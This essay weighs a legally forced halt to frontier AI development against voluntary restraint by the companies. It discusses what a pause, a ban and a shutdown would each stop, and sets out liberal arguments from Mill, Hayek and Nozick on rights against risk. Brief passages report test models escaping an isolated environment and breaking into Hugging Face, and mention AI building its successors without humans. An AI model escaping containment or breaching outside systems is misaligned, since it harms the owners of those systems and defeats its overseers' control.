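# Government Shutdown of AI Development or Voluntary Restraint: Freedom, Coercion and Who Should Decide

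## What a ban, a pause and voluntary restraint would each restrict

The dispute over halting AI development is about whether governments should force the companies that build the most capable AI systems to slow down or stop, or whether those companies should restrain themselves. Some legislators, researchers and campaigners want the law to require a halt, and a few want a permanent ban. Their opponents regard a forced halt as an illiberal restriction on people who want to build and use these systems. The argument goes back at least to 2023 and moved into ordinary politics in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) asked for limits on their own industry and two members of Congress proposed a ban.

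Much of the disagreement has been about what the terms mean. In 2023, a group of forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous held a written debate on pausing it, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, who argued in the debate for a pause while regulators got ready, was surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were opposing something that supporters had never suggested. This section therefore specifies what each proposal would stop, which depends on how companies make these systems.

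### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Making one starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly nudges the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next. This stage gives the model its basic abilities, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at one data center.

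Lawmakers who want a legal threshold at this stage usually base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can perform per second, the seconds they run, and the share of that capacity they actually deliver. A developer can estimate this before the run begins, so nobody has to wait to see what the model can do. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Training methods get more efficient every year, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, so in a few years a model below a fixed threshold may do what only a model above it can do today. OpenAI would rather measure the model itself, chiefly by "perplexity", a score for how well it predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that different labs calculate the score differently, UA.News reports.

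The next stage is post-training, "in which we steer how the model behaves", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Part of it is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. A company can halt some of this work and continue the rest, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

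Then the company deploys the model, often to its own staff first. Engineers call running a finished model "inference". Staff use the new model to help build the next one, among other things. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. People use the phrase both for the partial form, in which humans are still involved, and for the full form, in which they are not. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a process in which AI systems help to build their successors, "potentially with less human involvement", while Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes models that build better versions of themselves with no human input at all. The partial form has already begun, so a law against it would restrict the labs' daily work, while a law against the full form would mostly forbid a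 future practice.

Public release is the next point at which an official can block a model. After release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose weights outsiders can download. Any restriction on an open-weight model then has to apply to the people running copies of it. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) objects to such restrictions and describes a coalition of foreign policy hawks and safety activists that wants to stop companies from running open-weight models "on their own computers".

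A government can also restrict the data centers and chips that all these stages depend on. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, targets data centers. Fithian and more than twenty co-authors propose that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead produce "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of little practical use for training. Under their plan, people would keep their current chatbots, for perhaps ten years, but would not get new ones.

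### Pause, ban and "shutdown"

A pause halts specified development until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A ban is a prohibition that lasts until lawmakers repeal it. People use "shutdown" to mean at least three different things.

A government shutdown can mean switching off a system that people already use. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off customers' access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration put export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). Such an order does not by itself stop anyone from training the next model.

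Stopping AI can also mean halting new training, as the 2023 open letter asked and as Fithian's group proposes. Existing tools would keep working, but people would lose whatever the next generation would have given them. It can also mean permanently banning a kind of system, whether or not anyone has built it yet. In TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, a columnist responded to a newspaper's call for a "full stop" on AI by admitting to not knowing what one would look like. That seems a fair reaction to the phrase on its own.

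The companies' preferred word, "pacing", is no clearer. TechRadar remarked in September 2026 that it could mean almost anything until someone set a timetable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Both measures are narrow pauses in the sense given above. He therefore already accepts that the state may order a halt, and his disagreement with people who campaign for a pause is mostly about its breadth and length.

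### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence is, loosely, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but laws and companies define it quite differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas), covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

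OpenAI's leaders have set a much higher threshold for superintelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) uses the term for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). A system that only matched people in all areas would be illegal under the Sanders and Casar definition but would not count as superintelligence under OpenAI's. The company uses this distinction in *AI progress and recommendations*, which argues that AI at around today's level should face minimal new regulation and treats superintelligence as a separate case.

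President Trump has added a third usage. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So when the White House speaks of encouraging super intelligence, it may mean ordinary AI such as a chatbot.

### Forms of restraint, from least to most coercive

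Voluntary restraint is a delay, limit or safeguard that a developer adopts without any law requiring it and may withdraw. Coercion is the use of force or the threat of a penalty to make someone act or refrain from acting. Most real proposals fall between a free choice and a threat of prison, and a useful way to place them is to ask what happens to a company that refuses.

1. A company's own delay. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, Business Standard reports, and nobody could punish it for changing its mind.
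2. An industry standard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a testing body, probably paid for by the industry and modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, as described by Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.
3. A pledge made under government pressure. Six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026; Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction such companies has few clear limits, which makes it hard to know how free a signature is.
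4. Mandatory testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attack and report serious incidents.
5. Licensing. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports, so a company that heard nothing would have to wait.
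6. A pause by law. The same bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place.
7. A permanent ban. The bill would also prohibit superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the prohibition.
8. A treaty backed by force. None exists. Fithian's group studies a pause that the United States and China would both join and verify, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has supplied the element of force, writing that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

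One bill accounts for three of these, and a legislator could perfectly well support its licensing and reject its ban.

The order reflects how coercive each measure is, not how much work it stops. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, though no law required it to. A duty to test is far more coercive but can let every training run continue. A permanent ban on superintelligence would remove no products from the market if it defined superintelligence by a high enough threshold, while a temporary pause on advanced development would immediately idle thousands of researchers.

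### From the open letter to November 2026

- March 2023: More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts sign an open letter that asks all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- 25 March 2026: The data center moratorium bill appears in the Senate.
- June 2026: Trump signs an executive order that sets up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
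- 12 June 2026: Anthropic closes access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* notes, because models then could not act coherently on their own.
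- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill, which MeriTalk has Sanders introducing on 3 September.
- 29 September 2026: Companies sign the White House commitment.
- Early October 2026: Fithian's group publishes its plan for inference-only chips.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces Anthropic's delay and outlines a federal law. Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people.

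Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. The Business Times judges that the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections have made legislation more likely.

### The quarrel as each side would put it

Opponents of a halt object that the state would be restricting people who have done nothing wrong, forbidding them to build or use a tool because of what a different, later system might do. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that each lab already has an incentive to train its models safely and faces heavy liability if it does not. David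 Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, adds that compliance is a fixed cost that giants can absorb but small developers cannot, so a rule presented as a restraint on the largest companies would protect them from competition.

Supporters of a halt argue that when a few companies decide to train a system, they impose a risk on everyone else without their consent. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a statement from his office that the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, makes the legal argument that societies let firms run dangerous plants because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims afterwards, but nothing can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe. If that is right, a government that leaves the labs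 alone is also making a decision about other people's lives.

Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that people disagreed mostly about predictions and hardly at all about values. I doubt this is true of the wider public argument.

Someone may accept the gloomiest forecast and still deny that it entitles a legislature to forbid research. Others may think the danger is small but resent that nobody asked them.

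### The questions, in order

An answer to each of these narrows the next.

1. What exactly would the proposal restrict (chips, pretraining, internal use, release, or a whole kind of system), and until when?
2. Whose freedom would it take away, and is that a freedom to build, to sell or to use?
3. Does the risk to other people justify coercion at all?
4. How much evidence of that risk does a democracy need before it acts?
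5. Would voluntary restraint reduce the risk enough to make coercion unnecessary?
6. If it would not, who has the standing to decide: companies, experts, voters or legislatures?
7. Does the constitution allow the restriction, and may the executive impose it alone?
8. Can a drafter write it so that it catches the dangerous work and little else?
9. Can anyone enforce it, at home and against countries that refuse to join?

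## The case that a forced halt violates freedom

A law that halts AI development takes different freedoms from different people. A researcher may lose the freedom to run an experiment, a company the freedom to sell the result, and a patient or programmer the freedom to use it. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society*, a statement of the classical liberal view, divides the freedoms at stake into innovation, speech and choice, and its freedom to innovate covers making, buying and selling things. A statute can restrict some of these activities and leave others alone. Congress could let a company train and study a model but forbid its release, which would stop sale and use but not research. The plan from Fithian's group for inference-only chips would do roughly the reverse, stopping research on new models but not the sale or use of existing ones.

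Opponents of a halt usually defend all three freedoms at once. They have at least five arguments, which rest on different premises and support some of the freedoms better than others.

### The presumption of liberty

The oldest argument is about who has to justify themselves. It relies on what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people. It runs roughly as follows:

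1. People may do as they like unless someone has a good enough reason to stop them.
2. Whoever wants to restrict them must therefore supply the reason. They do not have to show that what they are doing is useful or wise.
3. Training a model harms no one by itself. A company performs arithmetic on machines that it owns or rents.
4. A legislature that forbids training is forbidding something harmless because of what may happen later, and until it justifies that, the ban is wrong.

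Law & Liberty takes its rule about the burden of proof from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who placed the burden on "the would-be regulator" in his 1983 book *Technologies of Freedom*. Pool also wanted governments to enforce the law after the fact and never by prior restraint. He was writing about electronic communication, so his rules apply to AI training only if training a model resembles publishing, and a pretraining run looks much less like speech than a chatbot's answers do.

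The case depends mostly on the claim that training is harmless by itself. Marc Andreessen defended a similar claim in a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, describing AI as a computer program like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people". The claim became harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the harm came from development and not from anything a customer did.

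In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, a reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) points out that testers had given the models internet access by mistake in the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. He accepts that the OpenAI case was a stronger example of lost control and concludes that evaluators should build better test environments.

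The owners of the breached systems probably do not care whether a model or a tester was at fault. But Londoño's reply still helps the liberal, because it suggests that a rule on secure testing would address the harm that has actually happened. Under the presumption of liberty, a government may not impose a large restriction if a small one would provide the safety it needs. Supporters of a halt must therefore show that better test environments would not contain the next models. If they can, they overcome the presumption, which only places the burden of proof on them.

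### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the presumption to technology policy. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should by default let people experiment with new technologies and address problems if they develop. He makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. The opposite policy is the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they may use it.

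Unlike the presumption of liberty, which is a claim about rights, Thierer's argument is mostly about what works. He argues that people find the faults in a technology by using it. Regulators who write rules beforehand have to guess at those faults, and when they guess wrong they keep out useful products. Courts and agencies can repair most of the harm that occurs. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which Thierer wrote with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole in April 2023 in answer to the open letter, lists the legal tools that already exist: civil rights and consumer protection law, agencies' power to recall defective products, rules for particular industries, and the common law. The three write that governments can develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

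Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, argue that the world has already seen what happens without a pause. They say the catastrophes that would have justified one did not happen, and that safety improved because companies deployed their models. This is a fair point against anyone who expected disaster from the models of 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about the far more capable systems that worry most supporters of a halt.

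Thierer's policy of permissionless innovation works only if the harm can be repaired afterwards, and he more or less concedes this by making an exception for serious harm. A supporter of a halt could accept the policy for nearly all software, including today's chatbots, and still claim that superintelligence falls under the exception.

### What no authority can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people who each know their own trade, customers and circumstances. No central authority can collect it, because little of it is written down and it goes out of date quickly. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he extended the point to progress in general, arguing that because nobody can tell in advance who will find a valuable use for a freedom, a society should leave it open to everyone, including the many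 who will never use it.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a government ordering a halt must judge that the danger outweighs whatever people would discover by continuing. It cannot know this, because the discoveries have not been made, and it will not find out later, because the halt prevents them. Law & Liberty uses the title of Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), to describe regulators who try to design the outcome of AI before it has developed. Koopman and Frazier apply the same idea to the halt itself. They argue that people understand a technology only by building and deploying it, so a pause cannot produce the well-designed institutions that its supporters want to build during it.

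Hayek objected mainly to planners directing what people produce, which a ban does not do. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that laws against poisonous substances or limits on working hours are compatible with a competitive economy as long as they bind all producers equally. By that standard, a flat prohibition above a published threshold is less objectionable than a licensing office that judges models one at a time, even though the prohibition may stop more work. The Sanders and Casar bill contains both, and Hayek's argument is stronger against its licensing than against its ban.

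If no authority can foresee where the technology is going, neither can the people running the labs, such as Anthropic's board. Hayek trusted markets to correct such mistakes because people learn from prices when they have got something wrong, but the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reflect the risk to people who never bought one. Frontier training is also not much like the scattered activity he had in mind, since a few companies plan it centrally and largely in secret.

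### Users, patients and small developers

Many people outside the AI companies could also lose from a forced halt. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society needs "experiments in living", because people differ and can find out what suits them only by trying it. AI is already part of many such experiments. Cato Institute's *Something Big Is Happening in AI* describes Thomas Wagner, whose son Max had a rare disease and was given a few years to live. Wagner used Google's Gemini to learn about the condition and correspond with experts, and by Cato's account this saved his son's life. Cato also describes Georgia Fort, an independent journalist who saves hours of work by having ChatGPT format her newsletters and edit her videos. An official would probably not have planned for either use.

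Thierer and his co-authors make the same case for hospitals. As members of a Chamber of Commerce commission, they learned at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they warn that a pause might delay or prevent such advances. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, goes further, calling it a form of murder to prevent AI that would have saved someone's life. This is a strange claim for a libertarian because it treats a failure to rescue as a killing, and libertarians normally deny that people owe strangers a rescue.

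The freedom to modify a model someone else has built is often the one that matters most to small developers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* defends open-source AI by comparing it to Linux, an operating system that anyone may inspect, improve and deploy, and that runs on over 96 percent of the top million servers.

Wagner and Fort both used chatbots that already existed. A halt to new training would have let them keep those chatbots, whereas a shutdown order like the one that closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have taken the chatbots away. A user who objects to a training halt is objecting to the loss of a tool that nobody has built yet, and it is not obvious that anyone can have a liberty to use a tool that doesn't exist.

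Mill regarded selling to the public as a social act that society may in principle regulate, so he did not defend the seller's freedom on the same ground as freedom of thought. But he thought that laws meant to make a product hard or impossible to get, such as restrictions on alcohol, opium and poisons, infringed the buyer's liberty. A ban on superintelligence has the same aim, so on Mill's view the people who would have used the system have a better complaint than the company that would have sold it. Their complaint is still subject to his harm principle, which lets society use power to prevent harm to others.

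To show that a government halt is worse than a voluntary slowdown, an opponent has to point to the coercion, because both can deprive people of the same benefits. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 over an alleged deal to slow development, which the consumers say will delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. A government halt would delay the same improvements. But when a company chooses to slow down, nobody has coerced its customers, and most liberals would say that they have lost a benefit without losing any liberty. Stories about what AI does for people therefore count against every slowdown, including voluntary ones.

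### Who gains power from a halt

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, told NPR that rivals who can no longer compete on quality either sell themselves to the market leader or close. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares a pause to India's License Raj, a system of industrial permits in which big firms prospered by hiring lawyers and befriending officials.

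Companies trying to catch up have as much commercial reason to oppose a freeze as the leaders have to want one. Whether they are right to oppose it depends on how the halt works. If it stops everyone at their current level, Bellamy's six-month gap becomes permanent. If it sets a ceiling, as in the 2023 letter's call for labs not to go beyond GPT-4, companies below the ceiling can keep advancing until they reach it, and the leaders lose their advantage. A voluntary slowdown raises the same problem. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, criticized a "privately coordinated slowdown", which he said would lock in the few labs with the most computing power and money.

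Power has also become concentrated without any halt. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, observes that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs have little access to state-of-the-art systems. So the fair comparison is between a market with a halt and the market as it is. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a regulated slowdown would make things worse, and raises the same concern as David Sacks about compliance costs. In *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), an Irish Times columnist finds the suspicion of a cartel natural but supports slowing down anyway, arguing that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants. That seems correct as far as it goes, since a company can have a selfish motive for proposing a rule that the public needs.

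Cato's writers have been more concerned about the power of the state. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven say they worry more about the government getting the power to pick winners in AI than about it picking the wrong ones. In a recent case of the kind they fear, the government labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to change its product to meet Pentagon demands. Officials could have canceled the contract and chosen another vendor instead, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes. An administration with the legal power to halt a company's training runs could make a much larger threat. *How Can We Develop AI That Helps, Rather Than Harms, People?* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, goes further and warns that strict controls and pauses would forfeit progress "while inviting tyranny". The Anthropic case does not prove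 anything so sweeping, but it is better evidence than the prediction of a cartel because it has happened. It is strongest as evidence against powers that officials can use at their discretion against a single company.

These objections to a forced halt leave room for some regulation. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that better solutions can balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". After the November elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, looked forward to light-touch regulation that deals with core concerns. Even the Daily Wire piece accepts guardrails for the largest frontier models, for autonomous systems with internet access and for AI tools connected to biological laboratories. Accepting those guardrails means accepting that the state may coerce AI developers for safety.

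### Which argument protects which freedom

| Argument | Freedom to research | Freedom to sell | Freedom to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of liberty | Strong if the work stays securely inside the lab | Weaker, since selling affects other people | Strong for private use |
| Permissionless innovation | Covers it if courts can repair the accidents | Its main concern | Covers it, since people find faults through use |
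| Hayek on knowledge | Strong, since nobody can foresee discoveries | Strong against case-by-case licensing | Strong, since users discover the uses |
| Experiments in living | Indirect | Only as a means to use | Its main concern |
| Concentration of power | Protects small labs and universities | Protects newcomers | Protects choice between suppliers |

Most proposals for a halt would stop training, which is research, but the most moving examples against a halt are about using AI. An opponent of a training halt therefore has to rely on the presumption of liberty and on Hayek, because the story of Wagner's son helps little. Someone who opposes switching off an existing model can use all three.

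### The liberal case for a halt

Some people who share these values favor a halt because they expect superintelligence to end the conditions in which individuals can run their own lives. Their argument applies even if the superintelligence isn't hostile. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse orders, strike or leave. That dependence protects ordinary people's rights, perhaps as much as constitutions do. A system that could do all of their work would end that dependence. Whoever controlled the system could then overrule everyone else, who would keep their civil liberties only as long as the controller allowed. They would be no better off if no human controlled it.

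A liberal who believes this can reasonably forbid one activity to preserve the others. Mill similarly thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be giving up the freedom that normally justifies letting people make their own choices. The case for interference is in one respect easier to make with superintelligence, since the people who would lose their freedom have not agreed to it.

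Both sides fear concentrated power, but they disagree about what would cause it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that centralized access to advanced models could give more power to a few officials and companies, and it recommends openness and distributed control. If everyone had a comparable system, perhaps nobody could dominate. But this would require the leading developer to share its best model even though it could keep it, and its rivals to stay close behind. Recursive self-improvement might let one developer pull so far ahead that neither condition held.

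This reply defeats the claim that liberal principles alone rule out a halt, but otherwise it mostly moves the dispute to questions of fact. One is whether anyone can build such a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and expects AI to transform the economy and society over decades. If this is right, a ban would restrict research to prevent a danger that doesn't exist. Another question is whether a halt would hold. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. If one of them built the system anyway, the others would have given up a freedom for nothing. The state would also need considerable power to police the halt, and a liberal has to count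 that power as a danger too.

If the facts favor the reply, it supports a narrower ban than some campaigners want. For instance, it gives no reason to withdraw today's chatbots. But it may support a lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of superintelligence would set. A system that only matched human ability, as in the Sanders and Casar definition, could still replace soldiers and clerks if it were cheap enough to run in millions of copies.

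Agreement on the facts would not end the disagreement over a forced halt. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, and that a government may not violate one person's rights to reduce the total number of violations. Someone who holds this view can agree that superintelligence would destroy freedom and still object to coercing a researcher who has wronged nobody. But Nozick did allow the prohibition of some acts that only might harm others, provided that the people disadvantaged by the prohibition are compensated.

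## When risk to other people justifies coercion

Nozick's exception in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* covers acts that only risk harming others. Training a frontier model is such an act, since most training runs hurt nobody. Supporters of a halt say that a government may still stop a training run, because exposing people to a chance of harm, which philosophers call risk imposition, can wrong them even if the harm never happens. Liberals have long accepted that some risks justify coercion, but they have struggled to say which ones.

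### The gap in the harm principle

Under the harm principle in Mill's *On Liberty*, the only good reason to use power over a person against his will is to prevent harm to others. His own good is not enough, so a government that followed Mill could not ban chatbots merely because they make their users lazy. The principle is easy to apply to a factory that poisons a river, but harder to apply to a company whose next model has only a small chance of doing something terrible.

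Mill took some account of risk. He required that the conduct be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", and in 1859 "calculated" could mean "likely". Later in the book he wrote that "a definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public is enough to take conduct out of the province of liberty, and one of his examples was a policeman who is drunk on duty. But he thought society should put up with "merely contingent" injuries for the sake of freedom. He never said how probable an injury must be before the risk of it is definite, so he can be quoted both by someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and by someone who puts it at one in a billion.

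Opponents of a halt can also draw on the same chapters. Mill warned that governments abuse their power to prevent wrongs more easily than their power to punish them, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier. He opposed banning poisons partly because they have innocent uses, and general-purpose models have far more. He accepted warning labels, but a label warns only the buyer and does not protect other people whom a model harms.

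### Why a right against risk would forbid driving

A strict right not to be put at risk would fill the gap, but it would also forbid nearly everything, because driving, flying and cooking with gas all put somebody else at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Nozick thought it especially awkward for believers in natural rights. They hold that stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so they cannot easily dismiss a risk just because the expected harm is tiny, and he could not see a principled place for them to draw the line.

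Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid paralysis: setting a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or allowing people to infringe the right as long as they compensate for it. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right seems doomed unless someone can adequately account for the threshold. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder accepts that a merely possible harm can infringe a person's rights, but weighs those rights against the rights of whoever imposes the risk.

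Other philosophers look at how a society shares its risks. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a pool in which each may impose normal risks of death on the others and must accept such risks from them in return. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

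Both ideas explain driving quite well. Road traffic kills roughly one American in 9,000 each year, but most of the people at risk also drive or receive goods by road, and all drivers must obey the same rules. By contrast, only a handful of companies can do frontier training, and nobody else can impose a comparable risk on them, so Fried's pool cannot justify the risk. Hansson's condition is easier to meet, since people who never train a model could still gain from better medicine or cheaper services. Whether they gain enough, and on fair terms, depends on how the companies and the law distribute the benefits.

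### Prohibit the act, or let the developer pay

Nozick asks whether people may cross the boundary set by someone's rights if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed it. He gives several reasons not to always allow this, including the fear it would cause. Suppose a stranger tells you he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month in dread. If the law generally allowed this, even people whose arms were never broken would be afraid, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. If victims receive only enough to make up for their loss, the person who crosses the boundary also gets the whole benefit of the exchange, whereas a negotiated price might have shared it. And there may be injuries for which no payment is enough.

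He does not forbid every crossing without consent either, because people cause accidents and often cannot identify their victims in advance. For an act that only risks crossing the line, he lists three policies:

1. Forbid the act and punish it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
2. Permit it if the actor compensates the people it actually hurts.
3. Permit it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

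Compensating actual victims is roughly what courts do now, and Thierer relies on it when he says the law can deal with problems as they arise. But compensation requires a victim who can receive the money and a developer who can pay it, and neither would exist if a model killed everyone.

Liability also works badly for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 0.1% risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it. Its expected loss is $1 billion whether the disaster does $2 trillion of damage or $200 trillion. Zuckerberg is right that liability gives labs a reason to be careful, but it gives them hardly any extra reason to prevent the largest accidents. Nozick worried about the same problem on a smaller scale, with people who take risks without the savings or insurance to cover the damage. He could not see why some should have to bear the costs of others' freedom.

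Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* judges risks by whether the harm could be repaired, rather than whether the victims could be paid for it. On one version of her principle, it is wrong to risk a repairable kind of harm on a scale that people could not realistically repair. For instance, engineers can replace a burnt-out transformer, but not every transformer in a country at once. A cyberattack by an escaped model might do damage on that scale without killing most people.

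Paying everyone in advance doesn't depend on anyone surviving to be paid, but it is prohibitively expensive. U.S. regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure economists derive largely from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. At that rate, compensation for a one-in-1,000 chance of death would be about $13,000 a person, or more than $4 trillion for the United States alone. No company earns that much in a year, and many people would refuse the money anyway.

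For a large enough risk of extinction, then, prohibition is the only one of Nozick's three policies that a government could carry out. A libertarian who follows him cannot rely on damages after the fact for such a risk. But Nozick gives no figure for "large enough", so this does not show that every risk of extinction justifies a ban.

Nozick also discusses whether people who obey a prohibition deserve compensation. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and Nozick thinks the people made safer by the ban should help pay his taxi fares. They would owe nothing to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use a dangerous process near their homes. Driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life, so losing it puts a person at a disadvantage, while the manufacturer loses only his most profitable option.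 A lab that could still sell its existing models seems much closer to the manufacturer. A small company that could do no other business might have a better claim to compensation.

### Whether each person could reject the risk

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, right and wrong depend on what people could justify to one another, so an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the two conditions that make this workable. First, objections must come from single individuals, so people cannot add theirs together. Second, it is unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Nobody may therefore kill one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because that person's objection is far stronger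 than that of any one of the ten million.

People whom an AI model might kill can object to its development. An investor's lost profit is a weak reason to proceed despite that objection. A much stronger reason is that a patient will die without a drug that the next model would help discover. A developer who makes this argument should have to show that finding the drug requires a system this dangerous. If a narrower tool would do, the patient loses little from a halt.

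Contractualists disagree about how to treat a harm that is only possible. Endörfer uses the example of airplanes that occasionally shed parts over people who never fly. Each of ten million people under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury, so about ten of them will get hurt. "Ex ante" contractualists judge the risk before any accident happens, so they discount each person's injury by its low probability and permit flying. "Ex post" contractualists count the injury in full because somebody will almost certainly suffer it, even though nobody yet knows who. On the usual reading, they would have to prohibit flying.

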